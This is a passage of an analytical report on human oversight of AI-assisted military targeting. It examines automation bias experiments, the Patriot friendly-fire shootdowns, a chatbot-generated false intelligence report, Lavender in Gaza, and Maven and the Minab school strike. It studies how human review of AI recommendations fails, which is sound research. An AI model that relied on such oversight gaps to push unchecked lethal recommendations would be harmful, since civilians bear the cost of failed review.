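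In the fourth row, the supervisor is as careful as in the second, but the machine has improved, so the supervisor now rejects about ten good recommendations for every error caught. Checking is still worthwhile if acting on a bad recommendation is more than ten times as bad as rejecting a good one. That is plausible for a strike on a school, but much less plausible for sending a drone to photograph the wrong hill.

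The catch rate also depends on whether the supervisor has any evidence that the machine lacked. If 60 of the 100 errors come from an out-of-date database, and the supervisor checks nominations against the same database, the supervisor could catch all of the other 40 and still have a catch rate of only 40 percent. All these figures leave out errors of omission. The clinic that the software never flagged is not among the 1,000 recommendations, so the supervisor's record will look the same whether or not anyone noticed it.

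### Why a better machine's errors are harder to catch

This is partly because improving the system changes which errors remain. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are obvious, such as a lake labelled as a hangar, and 20 are subtle. The supervisor catches 60 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones, or 50 in all. If the supplier then fixes all the obvious errors, the supervisor will catch two of the remaining 20. The catch rate falls from 50 to 10 percent, although the supervisor is working as carefully as before. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures, so a supervisor may face mostly subtle errors.

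Supervisors also change how carefully they check. The baggage-screening experiments showed that people stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. Someone who has checked 300 sound recommendations in a row has good reason to expect the next to be sound, and checking less is partly a sensible use of time. Kahn and colleagues quote a research review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

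A 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh suggests that a system's consistency can itself lead people to rely on it too much. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when it kept switching between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, they detected failures very well in either case, so they were evidently able to check the system but did so less when other work competed for their attention.

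This is not a reason to prefer a worse machine, because even in the last row of the table, where the supervisor has become much less vigilant, only eight errors get through instead of 50. But if headquarters then asks for ten times as many recommendations, 80 will.

### Cadets, civilians and the friendly aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran the most direct test of automation bias on a military group. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed an online survey that took a median of 12 minutes. They used the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

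In most rounds, a cadet gave an answer, received advice, and could then change the answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the survey described as either extensively tested or still being tested. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

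The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials (20 of 516), including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

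The cadets and the public were almost equally prone to algorithm aversion. By Kahn and colleagues' count, the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. The researchers conclude that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not protect them from aversion.

That conclusion looks doubtful, because the researchers counted any failure to switch as a rejection. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as averse. If the AI's advice was right in half of the 516 trials, and 77 percent of the cadets' first answers were right,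 as in the practice rounds, cadets needed to change their answer in only about 59 trials. The researchers counted 229 rejections, most of which were probably cases in which the cadet was already right.

By the same reasoning, the cadets' advantage over the public in resisting automation bias looks larger. The public scored only 52 percent in practice, barely above chance, so nearly half of their first answers may have been wrong before they received any bad advice. On this rough estimate, wrong advice led the public to abandon about a third of their right answers, compared with a tenth for the cadets.

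The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They scored higher on knowledge of AI, and West Point teaches all its cadets about working with it. But neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis took group membership into account. The cadets were also volunteers earning a small course bonus, a larger share were men, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues think the gap in time matters little because identifying the aircraft required no knowledge of technology. But the study was about how people respond to advice from an AI, which three years of using chatbots could have changed.

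The cadets also responded to what they were told about testing, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. For the public, the two figures were nearly equal. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. It was reasonable to respond to the label, but in this experiment the advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others. A real supervisor who believes a supplier's description of its testing could be misled in the same way.

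A survey of this kind can show that groups differ in how easily wrong advice sways them, and that a description of the adviser can matter. It can't supply an error rate for operators at a real post, because participants were not tired, had no other work to do, and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Because half of the advice was wrong, the survey did not test how people behave after hundreds of good recommendations. It also could not detect errors of omission, since participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Everyone committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, whereas a supervisor usually sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one.

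The public sample came from a larger experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge can make people overconfident. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered the questions on AI knowledge correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about experts. A short introductory course might therefore move some members of a unit from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much.

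### Experts with a deadline

Pathologists are closer to professional supervisors, because they judge images for a living. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The estimates came from a real AI, which was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

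The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But in about 7 percent of the AI-aided judgments, an expert changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine found rates between 6 and 11 percent.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made them worse, with final answers further from the truth. The experts leaned on the AI more when they were short of time. One way to measure this is the weight of advice:

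weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

An expert who first says 20 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Across the experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is about as good as the expert and reached its answer independently, but it is dangerous if the adviser is badly wrong. If a supervisor expects ten civilians in a building and the software estimates two, a weight of 0.5 lowers the figure to six, which could change a judgment about proportionality without the supervisor accepting the machine's answer outright.

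Experts who had more years of practice, or who had been confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident *while using* the AI relied on it more, so a supervisor's confidence at the console is a poor measure of how well they are checking its output.

The study can't establish how much of the 7 percent was due to AI, because nobody repeated the task without it. Estimates of tumour cells are notoriously variable, so some experts might have crossed the threshold in the second session anyway. The 28 people and 20 images also produced only 560 AI-aided judgments, of which 7 percent is about 39, too few to rule out a modest effect of time pressure on that rate. Other research on time pressure is mixed, and Rosbach and colleagues cite experiments in which it reduced reliance on automation.

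### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic query to identify it and got no answer. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

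The crew decided to fire, so they were formally in the loop, but they had little information besides the computer's label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board found that the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover weapons worldwide. Crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they had trained against generic threats instead of the ones Iraq was likely to use. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably also failed. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

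On 2 April, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 fighter for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the system's automatic mode contributed. After the first accident, crews kept their launchers on standby but left the system set to fire automatically. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare for a shot, and the system fired by itself. In this account, the time available for a veto would hardly have mattered, because the people involved did not realise they had already authorised the system to fire.

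The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. The board blamed equipment that was poor at identifying friendly aircraft, weak connections between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. But Iraq's attacks were light. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

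With those proportions, even an excellent classifier makes dangerous mistakes. One that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would produce about 13 missile labels during the campaign, and about four of them, nearly a third, would be friendly aircraft. A crew who knew only that the system was right about aircraft 99.99 percent of the time would fire. If they also knew how few missiles there were, they might use the minute to look for another explanation, although waiting could get them killed if the missile were real.

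### The report on the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

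The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, according to Schuler's (2026) summary of the story in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up this answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other report, and other parts of the military received it.

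Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. According to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials did not look more closely at the report until just before the operation, when they discovered both the use of AI and the mistake. They called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

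CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that its destination is also unknown. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. It is not publicly known what made the officials look again, which is what someone designing a review process would most want to know. If a routine check caught the mistake, the safeguards worked, though alarmingly late, but if somebody just happened to ask a good question, the next false report may get through. In either case, the officials had time to look because ships are slow, whereas a Patriot crew with one minute could not have traced a report back to its author.

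In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted a wrong answer from a machine, better than it fits the people who acted on the report. They apparently did not know that AI had helped produce it, and trusted a human colleague and a standard format. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see where the information came from.

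### Are operators or their orders to blame?

Some evidence suggests that automation bias may be a personal weakness. If so, armed forces should choose less credulous people and educate them better. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In the ship case, a different analyst might have checked the manifest.

The opposing view is that supervisors often rely on a machine because their organisation tells them to. Patriot crews had learned to trust the system and fire early, so the crew that shot down the Tornado was doing roughly what its training required. Crews from different units shot down the two aircraft within two weeks, which is hard to explain by any one operator's character. Writers on Lavender, the Israeli targeting software, disagree over the same question. Kahn and colleagues, who mostly treat bias as a human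 error, accept that procedures can also produce over-reliance. They argue that if senior officers write rules that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are at fault.

Orders to trust a machine are sometimes right. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the computer sets the correct angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The manual tells the pilot to stay "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely. This works because launches are much alike and the Navy has seen a great many of them. A Patriot crew had learned a similar habit of trust, but faced combinations of aircraft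 and missiles that no test had covered.

Procedures don't fully explain why some Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft. Most crews worked under the same doctrine, tracked friendly aircraft for weeks and shot none of them down. Chance played a part in which crews met a friendly aircraft at an angle that made it look like a threat, but the crews' judgment probably also affected whether they fired.

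Procedures should be examined before the people who follow them, because a bad rule can cause more errors than a careless reviewer. In the aircraft survey, 100 pieces of wrong advice would have led the cadets into about 8 errors and the public into about 18. A rule requiring reviewers to approve every nomination with a score above 0.8 would let through all the wrong ones above that score, whoever was on duty. So would a quota that leaves no time to open the image. The survey's rates won't hold in a real post, but a commander's rule can remove any difference between careful and careless reviewers, and a careful reviewer usually has no authority to cancel it.

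After a bad approval, investigators should therefore ask whether other trained people with the same screen, deadline and orders would have approved it too. If most would have, replacing the supervisor will not prevent another bad approval. Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments with whole teams could separate the influence of orders from that of individuals. Their survey could not do this because participants received no orders about how far to trust the machine.

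## Oversight of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran both used software to propose targets and left the formal decision to people. For both campaigns, this section covers how many targets there were, how many people reviewed them and for how long, what the reviewers could see, who could stop a strike, and what went wrong. Neither military has published its review logs or the number of its reviewers, so most of this information comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

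### Gaza: twenty seconds for each name

Lavender, an Israeli system, marks people rather than buildings, searching intelligence data for suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call described how the army used it (Fortune, 2024). Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers.

The program identified 37,000 potential targets, according to Nover in *Israel’s lethal AI*. One of Abraham's sources said the number kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. With a broad definition, the system also marked police officers and civil defence workers.

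Longreads (2024) quotes the article's main claims about review. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to find out why the machine had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. The army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

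At that speed, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of them would be wrong. According to +972, the rate came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen names. If the sample was 300, sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The rate would also change whenever the army changed its definition of an operative.

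Officers checked the target's sex because the armed wings have hardly any women, so a woman marked as a target was an obvious mistake. The check could not reveal that a man shared a militant's name or had a militant's old phone. If 15 of every 100 people wrongly marked were women, the check would catch those 15 and miss the other 85, however carefully the officer did it.

A target could also move between approval and attack. +972 reported that other software alerted officers when a marked man had gone home, and that the air force sometimes bombed the house after he had left because nobody had checked again. The officer who approved the name was not in a position to notice that the man had left.

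The Israeli military disputed this account. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military's position is that the software's output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, the military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

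The directive may be real and the officer may still have taken 20 seconds, because people under pressure do not always follow written rules. He was describing only his own habit, so other officers may have taken longer. Logs of which files each analyst opened, and for how long, could settle much of the dispute.

### The harm that commanders had already accepted

Later reporting attributed more of the responsibility to commanders' orders. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that, within hours of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, Israel's high command had authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. In earlier Gaza wars the limit had usually been five or fewer. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it still followed the law.

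This limit can matter more than the quality of the review. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people and 10 of them are wrong. Under a limit of 20 civilians per strike, a perfect reviewer would remove all 10, but officers could still risk up to 1,800 civilian lives in the remaining 90 strikes. Under a limit of five, a reviewer who approved all 100 strikes would allow them to risk up to 500. These figures are ceilings rather than predictions, since many strikes would endanger fewer people than the limit.

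The known error rate raises the same issue. If commanders had decided that one wrong name in ten was acceptable, an officer who approved a wrong name was working within their standard. The software still mattered, because an army needs thousands of names and addresses before it can bomb thousands of junior fighters' homes.

### Iran: a thousand targets on the first day

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. It had more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which according to CSIS is ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. By 11 March US forces had hit 5,500 targets, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The Post's sources said Maven suggested targets and supplied their coordinates.

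Saying that Maven "suggested" a target might mean that it found a missile launcher nobody knew about, or that it put a list analysts had built over decades into a useful order. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that military AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites such as bases come from the old lists.

Under the usual American process, legal advisers review each nominated target and a commander, generally at three-star level, approves it. The time this took per target in Iran is not public.

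The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy don't help much either. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent.

Developers have changed the software a lot since then. The figures also measure whether a system can recognise what is in a picture, not whether it can judge if a building is a lawful target. At the school in Minab, the mistake was about who used the building, and nobody seems to have mistaken its shape.

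### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school building in southern Iran was once inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a dividing wall appears between 2013 and 2016. The Post found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school was not hard to identify from public sources. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that it had a website and a local business listing, and that its playground markings were visible from space.

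The American record of the site was out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of potential targets, in which each location has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this site was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom). The person thought the number of targets could have overwhelmed the staff.

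The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its automated replacement is years late.

In 2019, almost seven years before the strike, an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. The analyst apparently had no effective way to take the building off the target list. Others reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated its entry. Senator Tim Kaine later wrote to the Pentagon to ask what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what review must follow (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026).

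The New York Times reported that the images in use when planning for the war began were seven years old. According to CNN's sources, as summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking, but senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". Analysts could not update everything before the attack began.

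In a July letter to the Pentagon, senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Ten analysts could have checked 1,000 fixed targets for 20 minutes each in less than one working week. The full list was longer and some sites would have needed more time, but the analysts were not under fire and the buildings could not move, so the lack of time was at least partly a decision about priorities.

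American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which people check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is not clear whether Centcom carried it out.

Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would normally take another look 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. This procedure is circular, because a reviewer has to notice something odd before requesting the comparison that would have shown the new wall.

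### The missing civilian-harm specialists

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Its teams of specialists also helped commanders make sure that targets were military (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 percent.

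The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the programme's main centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Centcom's own team shrank from ten people to one. If checking a site takes an hour, ten people working full time could check 1,600 sites in a month of 20 working days, while one person could check 160.

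Nobody from Centcom's team checked the school before the strike, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation that Калинин (2026) summarised in *Провал разведки и технологий* for the Ukrainian outlet Focus. More staff might not have been enough. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre.

### The strike and the dead

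Bloomberg's sources said the site was among those Maven recommended for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A person then presumably approved it, but that person's identity is not public. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and the ground beside it.

The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45 a.m., an hour after the bombing campaign began. That conflicts with the account of a father who told the Post that he reached the school at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. He spoke in the presence of a media organisation with government ties. His account still matters for oversight because a live view might have shown parents gathering at a supposed naval facility, though none of these accounts mentions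 anyone watching the building.

Counts of the dead also differ. Iranian authorities said in March that the attack had killed at least 175 people. Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated that figure and matched some names on the lists to labels on body bags. State media later reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, 182 in all (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). A United Nations communication in July gave a total of at least 168 deaths. Since 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children, somebody may have confused the two.

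The UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, also counted at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded. The two lower counts come from organizations outside both governments, although they may be based on some of the same records.

### What the inquiries have found so far

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the US military had evidence almost at once that something had hit the school site. Cohen, reporting for CNN, found that analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week and that their results pointed to an American strike. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence.

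A US official told Cohen that a separate inquiry, led by a general from outside Centcom, was meant to replace that stage. Its findings reached Centcom in April, and Centcom kept them. Only a handful of officers could see the interviews with people involved in the strike, so commanders still bombing Iran could not use them to avoid repeating the mistake.

The Pentagon had not published the results by 23 October. Bloomberg had reported a week earlier that officials planned to wait until after the November elections. The UN mission published its conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

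Without the official findings, four explanations compete, and each identifies a different failure.

| Explanation | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts failed to keep the records correct | The entry remained wrong for years, despite the note of 2019 | Why nobody caught the error during the planning |
| Commanders put speed first | CNN's sources say that senior officials bypassed the warnings | Who bypassed them, and whether the one for this site stood out |
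| Staff relied too much on Maven | Bloomberg's sources say that some expected it to find outdated data | Whether the people who approved this site thought so |
| The Pentagon had neglected civilian protection | Centcom's specialist team had one person left and did not check the site | Whether commanders would have listened to a larger team |

Albergotti's sources supported the explanation in the first row. In March, they blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists, and said AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Klare notes that officials told the New York Times much the same, calling it "human error in wartime". But many of Albergotti's sources were former officials describing how targeting usually works, and they spoke less than three weeks after the strike.

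The people who spoke to Bloomberg in September had taken part in the internal review, so they had probably seen more of the evidence. According to Калинин, they said that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to find outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Both sides have an interest in where the blame falls, since officers may prefer to share it with the software and Palantir may prefer to leave it with its customer.

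If the reviewers are right, this was automation bias by omission, in which people took the lack of an alert as a sign that the entry was current. The mistake is understandable, because someone who sees data from so many sources on one map may well assume that the software has compared them. This account is harder to reconcile with CNN's, in which warnings did appear. The warnings may have been in different software, or senior officers may have seen them while the staff who relied on Maven did not, but it isn't clear from the published accounts.

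The human-error explanation concerns how the entry came to be wrong, and the AI explanation concerns why nobody noticed, so the two are compatible. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with earlier American strikes, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people. Project Maven did not exist in 2015, so such mistakes can happen without AI.

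Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies failures that already exist, and the first day in Iran shows how. If 2 percent of the entries in a target database are wrong, a force that goes from 100 strikes a day to 1,000 will hit about 20 wrong sites a day instead of two. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the campaign.

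### Why reading the entry again would not have helped

With more time, officers in Gaza might have read the raw intelligence and found some of the mistakes. More time with the target database would probably have helped little in Minab, because the entry's category, coordinates and old image of a building inside a base were consistent with one another, as they would be in a correct entry.

Suppose a target list has 1,000 sites and 20 of them are really schools. If the entries for schools look like those for real military buildings, each site has a 2 percent chance of being a school, and that chance is the same after ten people have read its entry.

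Now suppose that recent satellite images show playground markings at 80 percent of schools but only 1 percent of military buildings. Among the 1,000 sites, 16 schools and about 10 military buildings would have visible markings. If the reviewer opens an image of this site and sees them, the chance that it is a school rises from 2 percent to about 62 percent, and no sensible person would approve the strike without finding out more.

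The only useful clue in the existing system was the age of its data. A seven-year-old image shows that nobody has confirmed what the building is now, even though it does not suggest that the building is a school. That was reason enough to look again, and the bypassed warnings were apparently meant to prompt that second look.

The analyst's note would have been better still, but a reviewer at Centcom who did not know it existed had no reason to search for it. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. That is fair to the command, which can order new images and have analysts search other databases, but less fair to an individual reviewer working through a queue, who may be able to do neither.

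### What has changed since the strike

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

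These changes address the main failure at Minab, since a comparison with public listings might well have found the school. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and a commander cancels the strike, the entry stays wrong until the responsible agency changes it, and another planner may find the same "naval facility" listed years later. The software also cannot tell who uses a building that has no website, listing or playground, so a clinic that moved into a former barracks last month could look exactly like a barracks.

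A flag also helps only if the people who receive it act on it. If senior officials bypassed warnings in February because they were in a hurry, officials could bypass better warnings in the next hurried campaign. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone now has to resolve a flag before a strike can go ahead.

The specialist staff have not come back. Two defence officials confirmed to The Intercept that the main centre still had nine people in the summer and that they could not investigate Minab. In a May report, the Pentagon's inspector general described the wider effort to protect civilians as largely "inactive".

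The centre has developed a prototype AI assistant that answers questions about civilians in an area. In an army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce a civilian assessment by 97 percent, which could allow one person to cover far more sites. The report gives no figure for how many schools or clinics the assistant missed, so it is unclear whether faster assessments would improve protection or overlook the same sites as before.

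### The case for AI-assisted review

Even so, the argument for using AI to check targets is strong. The Minab error persisted for years because nobody compared an entry with easily found information, and software can make that comparison for every site on a list. Targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times suggested an automatic check against services such as Google Maps. Albergotti thinks even a simple internet search could have prevented the strike.

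Checking the flags would take little staff time. If a tool checked the list of 1,000 sites, caught 16 of the 20 schools, and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the 980 military sites, analysts would have 114 flags to examine. At 20 minutes each, removing the 16 schools from the list would take 38 hours of work, or about a day for five people. Four schools would remain, and roughly six out of seven flags would be false, which could tempt busy staff to dismiss them. But a false flag causes only a short delay, so a tool far too unreliable for choosing targets could still be very useful for questioning them.

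The AI does different jobs in the two cases. Its mistakes add wrong strikes when it proposes targets. If it instead looks for reasons not to strike, most of its mistakes take up analysts' time, as long as nobody assumes that someone has checked every unflagged site. Bloomberg's sources described that assumption at Centcom, and a better checking tool would strengthen it.

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of human oversight at machine speed, so they should redesign it and use AI to improve it. He also notes that in British practice, a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise. Software that finds a school helps with the legal judgment but much less with the policy judgment, which may depend on how an ally or a nearby town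 would react.

Oliverio reports that witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Their warning fits Minab, where human approval evidently did not prevent the strike. But the approver there lacked the kind of information that an AI-assisted check could have supplied, so the warning does not count against such checks.

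Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have horrific accidents but, he says, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Even if that is true of cars, a similar claim about air strikes is hard to test. People can count car crashes and divide by miles driven, but the Pentagon stopped work on its database of civilian harm in 2025. Admiral Cooper said in May that Centcom had one active investigation into civilian casualties after using 13,629 munitions in Iran. He also said that the US had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Because the number of investigations depends on how much the military looks into, it is almost no guide to how often the targeting was wrong.

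### Somalia: an attempt to measure the effect

Outsiders have tried to fill this gap by studying older wars. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, examined American strikes in Somalia. Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, according to a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

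The method relies on timing because the US keeps secret which strikes used the software, so the result is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before the software arrived. Strikes then rose from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019, according to US Africa Command. If the average civilian harm per strike had stayed the same, the increase in strikes alone would have raised total harm by 80 percent. Estimates of civilian deaths in areas that al-Shabaab controls are also uncertain.

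The finding is more useful as a response to the claim that AI has already made strikes more precise. If Maven had sharply reduced civilian harm in Somalia, the numbers might have fallen despite the larger campaign. The study cannot rule out a small improvement in each strike, because the increase in strikes could have hidden it.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Syria that shows how accurate detection can lead to harm. During the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat later told NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

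An accuracy score for object recognition would count this case as a success, because the software correctly detected a vehicle. Without the software, the vehicle would have driven past unnoticed. Instead, the commander had to decide in the middle of a raid whether the people in it were a threat. To find out whether Maven makes strikes safer or more dangerous overall, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, which the Pentagon keeps secret, and whom each one killed, which by Cooper's account the Pentagon often cannot establish.

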